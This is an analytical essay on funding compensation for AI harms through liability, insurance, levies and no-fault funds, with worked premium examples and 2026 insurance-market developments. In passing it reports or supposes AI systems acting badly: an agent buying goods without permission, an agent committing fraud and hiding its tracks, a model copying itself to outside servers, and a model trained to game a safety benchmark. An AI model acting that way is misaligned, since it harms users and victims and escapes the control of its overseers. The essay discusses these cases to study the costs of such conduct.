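# Pricing uncertain AI harms in advance through levies, insurance and compensation funds

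## Which AI harms are hard to charge to anyone, and what are the three ways to pay for them?

When an AI system injures people, costs them money or damages their property, the usual remedy is a lawsuit afterwards under tort law. This works badly for some AI harms, because the victim cannot show who caused the harm or the firm responsible cannot pay. Lawmakers and scholars have therefore considered three ways to collect the money in advance. The first is liability insurance, which developers can buy voluntarily or the state can require. The second is a state levy on the development or use of AI. The third is a no-fault compensation fund, which pays people with certain injuries without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general-purpose models.

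Lawsuits can give firms a reason to take care, as well as compensating victims. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, explains this in a dictionary entry, Shavell (2008), *liability for accidents*. Suppose a firm spends x on precautions, and the chance of an accident that does harm h is p(x), which falls as x rises. The best level of precaution for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so its expected cost is the same sum and it picks the best x. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts set the required level correctly, the firm will meet it, because doing so costs less than being liable.

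The liability system is an expensive way to get money to victims. Shavell reports estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive, and concludes that if incentives did not matter, it would be better to drop liability and rely on insurance. So any substitute for lawsuits has to give developers a reason to be careful as well as pay the injured.

All of this assumes that the victim sues and wins, and that the firm can pay. Four cases show where AI breaks those assumptions.

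### The injured chatbot user

In the simplest case, the victim knows which product was involved. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that brings such cases, accuses the company of negligence in the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits the same month. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states chiefly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, a different charge from causing one person's injury.

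The defendant here is known and rich, but the plaintiffs have trouble proving fault and cause. To prove negligence, they must say what the developer should have done differently. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, points out that this means tying one harmful answer to one design choice inside a model with billions of parameters, usually without access to the model. There is also no settled standard of reasonable care, which makes it hard for a court to find a developer careless. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a policy report on harms from AI agents, treats this lack of clear development standards as a major barrier.

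Causation is hard to prove for a different reason. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania in their messages, and Hilbert multiplies this by 900 million weekly users to get 630,000 people. Some of them would have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and the estimate doesn't separate them from the people ChatGPT made ill. Each plaintiff has to show that they would not have fallen ill anyway.

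Responsibility is also harder to assign when a chatbot's seller did not build the model. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American firm's open model. If the chatbot gives wrong health advice, the local company is a fairly clear target for a claim, but the American firm's responsibility is unsettled.

### The fraud victim who cannot name the model

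Suppose a family receives a call in a relative's voice, pays a ransom, and learns that there was no kidnapping. The fraudster owes them the money but has vanished. At best the family has a recording, which may not reveal which company's system produced the voice. If the fraudster ran a downloadable model on a private computer, there is no account with a provider to trace. The family has to name a defendant before anyone can argue about fault, and it cannot. Suing every developer of voice models would not help, because liability law makes a firm pay only for losses it caused.

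When wrongdoers sometimes escape liability, economists usually recommend raising damages for those who are held liable. If victims identify the injurer one time in ten, damages of ten times the harm restore the incentive to avoid it, as Shavell explains. This fails when the chance of identification is close to zero, or when the multiplied damages exceed what the injurer owns.

Even a victim who finds a defendant may lose money under a shared-fault rule, which lets courts cut or cancel compensation if the victim was partly to blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American participants to act as jurors. One of the four scenarios was a fake kidnapping in which the victim's TikTok videos had supplied the voice. Participants first divided blame among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI system. After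 being told that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, they divided the blame again. Some 36% had put part of the blame on the AI. In between 27% and 73% of those judgments, depending on the measure, some of that share moved to the victim or the user. The exact percentages should not carry much weight because this was an online exercise with short written scenarios and no deliberation among jurors.

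The shift can be costly for victims, though. Haykel counts five American jurisdictions where a victim who is 1% at fault recovers nothing, and 33 states that bar recovery once the victim's share of the fault reaches about half.

A similar problem arises when the model is known but nobody was clearly careless. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals identities and covers its tracks. The user could not have detected this, so the victims must prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the harm, which may be impossible.

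### The small loss spread over millions

In February 2025 OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission. Haykel uses the incident to show that safeguards fail. It also shows why nobody sues over such losses. The loss is real and the product is known, but fault is arguable and a lawsuit would cost many times the sum at stake. If the same failure hit a million customers, the losses would total over $31 million, and the developer might still never be sued.

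Shavell notes that a precaution costing one hundredth of the harm might prevent it entirely, but if each victim's loss is smaller than the cost of suing, no one sues and the injurer has no reason to take the precaution. Victims often do not know they have been harmed. Hilbert cites a discriminatory surcharge that adds $765 million a year to the interest paid by Black and Latinx borrowers, but an individual borrower would struggle to notice their share on a loan statement.

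Class actions, in which one lawsuit represents many people, partly solve this problem. Lawyers proposed one against OpenAI in October 2026 over its acquisition of children's data. Class actions work best when the victims share a defendant and have suffered similar harm.

### The catastrophe larger than the developer

In the last case, the harm may be easy to prove but impossible for the injurer to pay for. An injurer is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the firm, any further harm costs it nothing, so it takes too little care and does too much of the risky activity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) gives two examples of a possible AI catastrophe. An AI coding agent could introduce a bug into a core technology platform and cause widespread shutdowns, or a model still in testing could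 copy itself to outside servers and commit major cybercrimes. The coding bug would also be a correlated loss, meaning that many firms suffer at once from a single cause.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked whether developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm. Based on finances from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. Several start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. The leading start-ups have grown enormously since, so a $20 billion liability threatens them less now. But $20 billion is only the limit of what insurers could cover, and the damage could be greater. Tran considers AI-enabled military escalation and cyberattacks whose consequences would exceed the capacity of any single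 state.

It is less clear how much judgment-proofness affects developers' behaviour today. Trout first presented it as the industry's main distortion, but after closer study came to think that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter more.

### Insurance, levies and funds

With car insurance, a familiar form of liability cover, a driver pays a premium in advance. If the driver injures a cyclist, the insurer pays the cyclist up to the policy limit, unless an exclusion (a clause removing a named kind of loss) applies. The insurer generally owes nothing until the driver does. This is a problem for AI harms because a fraud victim who cannot identify a liable firm cannot identify its insurer either. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), insurance settles who pays, but some other rule has to settle who is responsible.

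A levy is a charge that the law imposes on an activity or product, whether or not it has harmed anyone. American fuel taxes, for example, help pay for highways through the Highway Trust Fund. An AI levy could be based on computing power, electricity, revenue or the volume of text a model processes. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, note that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They also warn that tax revenue reaches injured people only if a statute reserves it for them.

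A no-fault fund compensates people without requiring them to prove carelessness. In the American vaccine scheme, an excise tax on every dose finances a fund that compensates people for certain injuries. Levies and funds are therefore often used together, with the levy raising the money and the fund paying it out, whereas an insurer does both.

| | Lawsuit alone | Liability insurance | Levy | No-fault compensation fund |
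|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays** | The firm that a court holds liable, or that settles | The insured firm pays premiums; the insurer pays the victim | Every firm or customer the law names | Usually the levy's payers, sometimes taxpayers |
| **When** | After the harm, often years later | Premium before the harm; compensation after it | Before the harm, on a fixed schedule | Money in before the harm; compensation after a claim |
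| **What triggers payment to a victim** | A judgment or settlement | The insured firm's liability for a loss the policy covers | Nothing, unless the law directs the revenue to victims | An injury that meets the fund's criteria |
| **What the victim must prove** | Cause and loss, plus fault under negligence | The same as in a lawsuit | Nothing, since there is no claim to make | A qualifying injury and whatever link to the product the fund requires |
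| **What sets the price** | The harm that occurred | The insurer's estimate of the firm's future liability | The rate and base in the law | The fund's expected payouts, shared out by a formula |

### Charges that reward care and charges that only reduce activity

These charges make AI safer only if they contain a risk signal, meaning that the charge falls when the developer becomes safer. Suppose each of a developer's releases has a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm, an expected harm of $2 million. A $500,000 testing programme would cut the chance to 1% and the expected harm to $1 million, so it is worth the money. If an insurer can see the testing, it can lower the premium from $2 million to $1 million, leaving the developer $500,000 better off. If the insurer cannot see it, the premium stays at $2 million and the developer is $500,000 worse off. Risk-based pricing charges each payer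 according to the harm it is expected to cause. One version, experience rating, adjusts the charge to the payer's past claims.

The example concerns care, which is how cautiously a firm does something. Activity is how much of it the firm does. Trout notes that a driver's activity is the number of miles driven, and care is the caution taken on each mile. A developer's activity might be the number of releases or users, and its care the testing and monitoring for each one.

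Negligence law mostly considers how carefully someone acted. Weil observes that when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a company used established safety techniques but not whether it should have built the system at all. Under negligence, a careful firm therefore pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it does too much of the risky activity.

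A flat levy has the reverse weakness. If the levy is $2 million per release, the developer will drop any release that would earn less than that. It will not buy the testing programme, because the levy is the same with or without it. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) proves that when a tax depends only on the amount of activity, firms take no precautions. The best such tax can only produce the right amount of an activity that is more dangerous than it needs to be.

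Liability does little to encourage precautions if victims seldom sue. In the testing example, suppose victims recover their losses 30% of the time. The programme then saves the developer only $300,000 in expected damages, less than its $500,000 cost, so the developer skips it. If victims recover 60% of the time, it saves $600,000 and the developer buys it. Shavell shows that liability works better than the tax only when the chance of suit is above some threshold, and that the best policy uses both. Injurers who are sued should pay in full, and a tax should cover only the expected harm for which no one is sued. With a 60% chance of recovery, the tax would be 40% of the remaining $1 million in expected harm, or $400,000 a release.

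Shavell conjectures that taxes suit air pollution, where the source is hard to prove and a unit of pollutant does similar harm whoever emits it. He conjectures that liability suits oil spills, where ships and precautions differ greatly. AI fits neither description well. Victims of voice-cloning fraud, like victims of pollution, rarely find anyone to sue, but AI developers probably differ as much as tankers do in how dangerous they are. A levy set at the average danger would overcharge the safest developers and undercharge the most dangerous.

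The result also assumes that the state cannot observe precautions well enough to tax firms according to them. Faivre and Cen mention credits for firms that meet safety benchmarks, which would make a levy partly reflect risk. But they add that credits are harder to define and enforce, and that firms may game them. For example, a developer could train its model to pass the benchmark and pay a lower levy without making the model any safer.

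Insurance can create moral hazard, a weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. In Shavell's account, an insurer that can observe how much care a customer takes avoids this by basing the premium on it. An insurer that cannot will usually sell only partial cover, so that the customer still bears some of the loss from an accident. A fund can also create moral hazard if developers know that it will pay for their failures while their contributions stay the same.

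Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest buyers to want cover most when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Haykel describes how it could undo a voluntary compensation fund. The developers with the safest systems leave because they do not want to subsidise riskier competitors, so contributions have to rise or payments to victims have to fall. Compulsory membership keeps the safest developers in, but they still subsidise riskier ones unless contributions vary with risk.

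## How can a price be put on a harm with almost no loss record?

To charge a developer according to its risk, an insurer has to estimate how often harm will happen and how much it will cost. Car insurers estimate both from the claims of millions of drivers. An insurer covering frontier developers against a catastrophe would have perhaps a dozen customers and almost no past losses to work from. Insurers have faced this problem before with nuclear reactors, terrorism and pandemics, and their results ranged from good to ruinous.

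### From expected loss to premium

Suppose an insurer is pricing a policy with a $300 million limit for a frontier developer. It estimates a 1.6% chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole limit and, for simplicity, ignores smaller accidents. The expected loss is the frequency times the severity, 0.016 × $300 million, or $4.8 million a year.

An insurer that charged only $4.8 million would lose money even if its estimate were right, because it also has to pay underwriters, brokers and taxes. These costs tend to grow with the premium, so insurers usually express them and profit as a share of the premium. If that share is 20%, the premium must be $4.8 million ÷ 0.8, or $6 million.

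The next charge is for volatility. An insurer of 100,000 cars can forecast its yearly claims closely because most crashes are independent. Claims on the developer's policy will probably be zero for decades and then $300 million. The insurer has to keep money ready for that year, and its investors want a return for putting the money at risk. It doesn't need to set aside the full limit, because its other policies are unlikely to pay out at the same time. If it sets aside $90 million and investors want 8% a year above the return on safe assets, that costs $7.2 million. This is more than the expected loss and raises the premium to ($4.8 million + $7.2 million) ÷ 0.8, or $15 million.

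The last charge is for ambiguity, meaning doubt about the 1.6% itself. Perhaps half the insurer's experts think the chance is 0.2% and half think it is 3%. For one policy in one year, only the average matters. But if 3% is right, the insurer is undercharging every similar customer every year, and selling more policies makes things worse. Competition adds another danger: a customer who collects several quotes will buy from the insurer with the lowest estimate, which may be the one that guessed too low. If our insurer therefore raises its expected loss by half, to $7.2 million, the premium becomes $18 million. The whole calculation is:

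Premium = [frequency × severity × (1 + ambiguity loading) + capital set aside × extra return] ÷ (1 − share for expenses and profit)

The result is 3.75 times the expected loss. I chose these loadings for illustration, but large ones are common in models of this market.

 

In a simulation of firms adopting AI, *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) uses a pricing multiplier of 2.95 to cover expected and extreme losses, expenses and capital. This multiplier is also an assumption, not a market price. Another check is the loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out as claims. Trout gives 40% to 60% as the usual target and treats anything below 40% as a sign of overpricing. The $18 million premium has a loss ratio of 27% if the 1.6% estimate is right, and 40% if the more cautious figure is.

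### What a frontier developer might pay

Trout asked insurers what they would charge if a law required frontier developers to carry catastrophe cover. Their answers suggested that a few specialist insurers might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of roughly 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects that too few insurers would offer cover much beyond $500 million. These figures come from conversations, and no insurer had issued them as quotes.

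At 6% to 10%, a $300 million limit would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout puts typical cyber insurance at 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, or $150,000 to $1.5 million for the same cover. Professional liability insurance for technology firms typically costs 0.3% to 3%, or $900,000 to $9 million. The gap with cyber insurance can be smaller for big customers, because very large and complex cyber policies occasionally cost about ten times the usual rate.

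It is tempting to read a 10% rate as a forecast of one disaster every ten years. That would be correct only if the insurer spent the entire premium on claims and every claim used up the limit. Taking the loadings off one at a time gives much lower figures:

| Yearly chance of a $300 million claim | Premium of $18 million (6%) | Premium of $30 million (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| If the whole premium pays for claims | 6% (1 in 17 years) | 10% (1 in 10 years) |
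| After 20% for expenses and profit | 4.8% (1 in 21) | 8% (1 in 13) |
| After $7.2 million for capital | 2.4% (1 in 42) | 5.6% (1 in 18) |
| After removing the 50% ambiguity loading | 1.6% (1 in 63) | 3.7% (1 in 27) |

The answer depends heavily on the capital charge. An insurer that set aside the full $300 million at 8% would need $24 million a year for capital. A $30 million premium leaves exactly that much after expenses, so the 10% rate would include nothing for claims. The same price could therefore come from an insurer that expects a disaster about once a generation, or from one that has no strong view of the risk but charges for the capital the policy ties up.

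The same premium implies a higher chance of an accident if the typical claim is smaller. A premium that matches a 1.6% chance of a $300 million claim also matches a 4.8% chance of a $100 million one.

The limit also weakens the reward for safety. Suppose the developer convinces the insurer that it has halved the 1.6% chance to 0.8%. The expected loss with its ambiguity loading falls to $3.6 million, the capital charge stays the same, and the premium drops from $18 million to $13.5 million. If the accident would do $10 billion of harm, halving its probability is worth $80 million a year to society, but the premium falls by only $4.5 million. The rest of the incentive has to come from the developer's own liability above the limit, which is capped at what it can pay.

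### Estimating a rate from a handful of years

Insurers rarely rely on a customer's own record alone. They blend it with a prior estimate, usually the rate for similar customers, and give the record more weight as it grows. Actuaries call this credibility weighting:

Estimate = Z × the customer's own rate + (1 − Z) × the prior rate, where Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of years on record, and k is the number of years of evidence the prior counts as. Suppose the prior is one catastrophe in 50 years, or 2% a year, and the insurer sets k at 100. A developer with ten clean years has a Z of 10 ÷ 110, about 9%, and its estimate falls from 2% to 1.8%. One catastrophe in those ten years would raise the estimate to 2.7%. Ten clean years would cut the expected-loss part of the premium by less than a tenth, so experience rating gives a developer little reason to prevent rare disasters.

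Pooling the whole industry's record still leaves the rate of harm uncertain. Ten developers with five clean years each provide 50 developer-years. If the true rate were 6% a year, the chance of 50 clean years would be about 5%, so the record makes rates above 6% unlikely. But it is too short to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 0.1%, and the expected loss is 20 times higher at 2%.

When claims are this rare, the price depends almost entirely on the prior, which has to come from something other than claims. Trout reports that insurers then model the causes of loss, which costs more than counting claims and usually makes sense only when losses could be severe. This method is most common for natural catastrophes. A hurricane model simulates thousands of possible storms, estimates the damage each would do to particular buildings, and adds up what the insurer would owe, so insurers can price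 the risk of storms that have never happened.

A model of an AI accident could work the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a coding agent writes a dangerous bug into widely used software, a 25% chance that testing misses it, and a 30% chance that monitoring fails to contain it. Multiplying the three gives a 1.5% chance of an accident each year. An insurer can check each number separately. Better monitoring lowers the price before any accident happens, because cutting its failure rate to 15% halves the chance of an accident.

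The multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the bugs that testing misses are also the hardest to spot in use, monitoring might miss 80% of them, and the yearly chance would be 4%. The model also can't price a chain of events that its builders never thought of.

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, a group that includes insurers and researchers, propose using tests of AI systems in place of the missing claims data. An insurer would estimate how often a system fails by running it repeatedly on tasks like those it will do for the customer, and how bad a failure could be by hiring people to attack the system and see what they could make it do. The insurer would then multiply severity, probability and the amount of use, and adjust for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of correlated losses.

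Trout and colleagues argue for testing partly because claims data go out of date too quickly. They cite evidence that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that pace, a year-old claim involves an agent that could handle tasks only an eighth as long. Frequency and severity are also moving in opposite directions. According to a count by one co-author's company, AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the incident data are noisy and cover a short period. Over roughly the same years, the worst cases went from a chatbot inventing a refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. An insurer that extrapolated from the falling incident rate alone could badly underprice the risk.

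Tests show only how often a system fails in situations the testers imagined, and nobody can check how well the scores predict losses until claims accumulate. Some insurers prefer to wait for claims. Trout describes the usual approach to a new market as selling small policies, adjusting as losses arrive, and sometimes underpricing to win customers and gather data faster. An insurer can't do this with catastrophes, because the first loss might bankrupt it.

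### How insurers priced reactor accidents

Nuclear power is the best evidence that insurers can price a rare catastrophe. When private companies first considered building reactors in the 1950s, insurers had no accident record to work from. *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, an actuarial paper from the end of that decade, describes the hazard as unprecedented and hard to rate. Insurers shared the risk by forming two pools in the spring of 1956, the larger of which soon had 141 member companies. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act required operators to carry insurance and promised government money for losses above it. Today owners buy $500 million of private liability cover for each reactor site, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a fact sheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

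American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells this cover, employs engineers who inspect the plants. Its *Engineering for Safety* lists rating among the purposes of these visits, which supplement inspections by the regulator and the industry's own safety body. The findings feed into an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's base premium. The factor includes radiation exposure, the plant's record with the regulator, significant events and the condition of the containment building, among other things. All of these can get worse long before an accident, so the insurer can raise the price without waiting for a claim.

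The ratings seem to measure something real, because Trout reports that they correlate with the regulator's reports and with the industry body's safety index, which is usually private. Trout and colleagues estimate that premiums differ between plants by up to about 40%.

There is also some evidence that the overall price was about right. Trout reports that in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a 1981 study for the regulator, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues used premiums to infer the accident rate that insurers were assuming. They estimated about one serious accident, meaning damage to the reactor core, every 400 reactor-years. The government's main safety study, published in 1975, had estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years, a rate 50 times lower. Trout says that a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

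This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to price AI accidents, but I would not lean on the 1-in-400 figure too heavily.

Premiums contain loadings, and an accident rate inferred without removing them would make insurers look more worried than they were. Inferring the rate also requires assuming how much each accident would cost the insurer, since a damaged core may harm few people outside the plant. The study appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident, while the government's estimate came four years before it, so hindsight may have helped the insurers' side of the comparison.

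Insurers have grown more comfortable with nuclear risk. Trout notes that they have been keeping more of it themselves and passing less to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. American Nuclear Insurers has no competitor for this cover, so it can also recover from a large loss through many years of later premiums, which should lower what it charges for volatility. Even so, the maximum cover it offers has barely grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

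Insurers would find it harder to set premiums by inspection for AI than for nuclear plants. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and about eight months for AI agents. An engineer's report on a reactor stays useful for years, but an AI developer may replace the inspected system before the policy expires.

### Two risks that insurers left out of the price

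Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but Trout finds that insurers reacted little to them. The September 11 attacks then caused about $32.5 billion in insured losses, and insurers rushed to exclude terrorism or raise prices. The premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. The danger to O'Hare can't have grown that much in a few months, but insurers had lost much of their capital and had suddenly noticed the risk.

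COVID-19 surprised a different group of insurers. Those selling business interruption insurance, which replaces a firm's income when it has to stop operating, had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them. Cyber insurers also took unexpected losses as criminals exploited the move to remote work. Life insurers did fairly well because their models already included epidemics.

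Trout concludes that insurers are competent at pricing risks they know about but can't quantify, and fail when they haven't thought of a risk. But before the pandemic, some insurers had been modelling pandemics for years while others were covering the same event without charging for it. So each insurer has to work out which of its own policies would pay if a danger happened, even when others in the industry already know about it. Trout and colleagues warn that most of the risk from AI agents is now covered by older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, much as terrorism was in 2001.

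Insurers may not price a risk even when they are aware of it. Alarming stories about the Y2K computer bug made them take it seriously, but Trout reports that they responded by excluding it from policies and pressing customers to fix their software.

### Pricing an AI agent from its log

Routine work by AI agents leaves much more evidence than catastrophes do, because software can log every action the agents take. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, tried to use such logs to set premiums. They price each task for a particular customer, because the same mistake can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank.

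Their method sorts each action in the log into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores the action on how hard it is to undo, how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it came, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The score for how hard the action is to undo multiplies the other factors, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The task's overall score is 60% the average action score and 40% the average score of the riskiest fifth of actions. A formula converts this score into a probability of failure, and the method combines that probability with the customer's assets and policy terms to calculate an expected claim.

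In one example, an agent has to repair some date-handling code and then update a company's live database. Only two of its ten actions, the code edit and the database update, change anything, and it makes the update without a trial run. Xu and colleagues estimate a 22.1% chance of failure, so with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. They add 5% of that as a margin. They also estimate that the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes is about $18,327, and add 30% of that and a $50 fee. The premium comes to $12,324, or 42% of the amount at stake.

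Few customers would pay that premium, and it would be better to stop the agent before it touches the database, which the method would also do. The tail charge may be too small. If a failure costs the full $29,200 and happens 22% of the time, the worst 5% of outcomes are all total losses. Using $29,200 as the tail figure raises the premium to about $15,600.

Xu and colleagues tested the approach on 25,000 simulated tasks. A flat price for the whole product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for their method. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms received an implicit subsidy of up to $55,000. The low-risk customers in the simulation then left, which is adverse selection.

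The $569 is weak evidence of how well the method would work for a real insurer, because the simulation generated each log from the task's true probability of failure, so the logs were bound to be informative. On 5,000 real logs from coding agents, the score was much weaker. Given one failed run and one successful run, it would rate the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more complex model that was harder to explain to customers reached 68%.

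The dollar amounts are also estimates, because no body of settled claims for AI agents exists yet. Xu and colleagues based the size of losses on scenarios and 31 public cases. An expert accepted 295 of 300 suggested labels without changes, but people tend to agree with a suggested label more often than they would choose it themselves. Xu and colleagues say the results can be used to rank pricing policies but not to set final rates.

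The finding about prevention is probably more useful. Accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses, because they only moved the cost to the insurer. On 1,000 real coding logs, using the same scores to send risky actions for review cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, with reviewers checking 18.8% of tasks. Blocking dangerous types of action instead required intervention in 25.7% of tasks and left larger losses.

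Better prediction did not make the insurer solvent either. With the 30% tail charge from the worked example, premiums covered claims and administration only 23.8% of the time. Raising the charge to 100% increased that to 79.8%, but cover then made financial sense for only about half of the simulated tasks, or two-thirds if the insurer could also step in to prevent losses.

Xu and colleagues show algebraically why correlated losses make the problem worse. Suppose a model that all the customers share has a 1% chance each year of a fault that would add $100,000 to each customer's loss. The expected extra loss is $1,000 per customer. If losses were independent, the average loss per customer would vary less from year to year as the insurer signed up more customers. With the shared fault, the standard deviation of that average never falls below about $9,950, however many customers there are. The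 insurer needs a large volatility charge, an exclusion for shared faults, or someone else to bear that part of the loss.

The method also works only for agents with a fixed job and limited permissions, since otherwise there are no comparable logs to learn from. Xu and colleagues exclude open-ended agents and those that set their own goals. A company could use the method to price the risk of an agent that processes refunds, but a frontier developer could not use it for the underlying model, which thousands of customers use for different purposes.

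## What insurance against AI harms can be bought in late 2026?

A company seeking insurance against AI harms in December 2026 can check its existing policies, most of which predate generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), or buy one of a few new policies written for AI. Insurers have started excluding AI from the older policies, and the new ones are still small.

### Exclusions in ordinary business policies

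Commercial general liability insurance pays when a business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. The standard policy did not mention AI, so insurers covered an AI accident like any other. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers had the same problem with hacking twenty years ago, when they were paying for data breaches they had not priced into their policies. They responded by excluding hacking and selling separate cyber policies.

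Most insurers build their general liability policies on forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation). CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for products a firm has sold and work it has finished.

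The CG 40 47 exclusion applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained model able to create content or responses. The definition does not specify how much the AI must have contributed for the exclusion to apply, for example when a ladder collapses after an engineer changed half of a chatbot's design for it. Lyons expects disputes over what the new clauses cover.

Some insurers have written broader clauses of their own. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, quotes one from W.R. Berkley that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Liability insurers usually pay for the policyholder's lawyers and any damages, so a firm could lose cover for its legal defence because a plaintiff alleged that it used AI. Plaintiffs who want the insurer to pay would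 then have a reason to leave AI out of the complaint.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. CSIS names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax among the companies seeking them. In April *The Information* reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. Insurers may not use the exclusions they file, so that figure doesn't show how many policies now contain one. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed.

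A lawyer interviewed by Jergler thinks wider use will follow the filings. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and most customers had not checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

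Other insurers cover AI losses but add a sub-limit, a lower cap for one kind of loss. A $10 million cyber policy might pay at most $500,000 for losses involving AI.

CSIS also measures the retreat with a table that sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight kinds of business policy. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are covered, nine have limited cover and 90 are excluded. These counts overstate the effect of the new clauses, because the table adapts a 2023 analysis by the broker Aon that predates the ISO exclusions, and because many of the gaps have little to do with AI. Employment insurance, for example, is not meant to cover product recalls, whatever their cause.

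An exclusion applies equally to careful and careless firms, so it does not show which are riskier. But it removes moral hazard, at least at firms with enough assets to pay for the harm. If a small firm cannot pay, the exclusion leaves the victim with little to collect.

CSIS argues that many businesses treat an activity they cannot insure as effectively prohibited. This is plausible for a supplier whose customers demand proof of insurance before signing a contract, but less so for the largest AI developers, which have kept growing while carrying far less insurance than their lawsuits could cost.

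### Policies written for AI

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, sells a product called aiSure to firms that build or use AI. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, describes how it works. Experts examine the AI system, and Munich Re bases the price on the model's error rate. One version pays for the customer's own financial losses when the AI fails, without anyone having to sue. According to CSIS, Munich Re has insured the performance of a mortgage-screening tool after evaluating it.

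This is a clear example of risk-based pricing but, like the log-based premiums of Xu and colleagues, it suits a tool with a single job. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine says in a contribution to the Geneva Association's report that even when a firm uses a general-purpose model for a specialised job, the model can answer so many other questions that it is extremely difficult to foresee every possible incident.

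Armilla offers an AI insurance policy backed by syndicates at Lloyd's of London. It pays legal costs, damages and other liabilities when a model underperforms, including by making errors or inventing facts. It also covers regulatory violations. Because the policy covers AI explicitly, customers don't have to argue that an older policy covers it implicitly.

Other policies cover narrower risks. PICC, a Chinese insurer, is piloting one that covers companies when their AI services generate content that infringes someone's copyright or portrait rights or damages their reputation. It pays only if the victim files a claim with a court, arbitrator or authority during the policy period. AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policies that covers tampering with training data, negligent use of data without permission, and liability under the European Union's AI Act. It is mainly for companies that develop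 and run their own generative models, so a business that only uses ChatGPT may not benefit from it.

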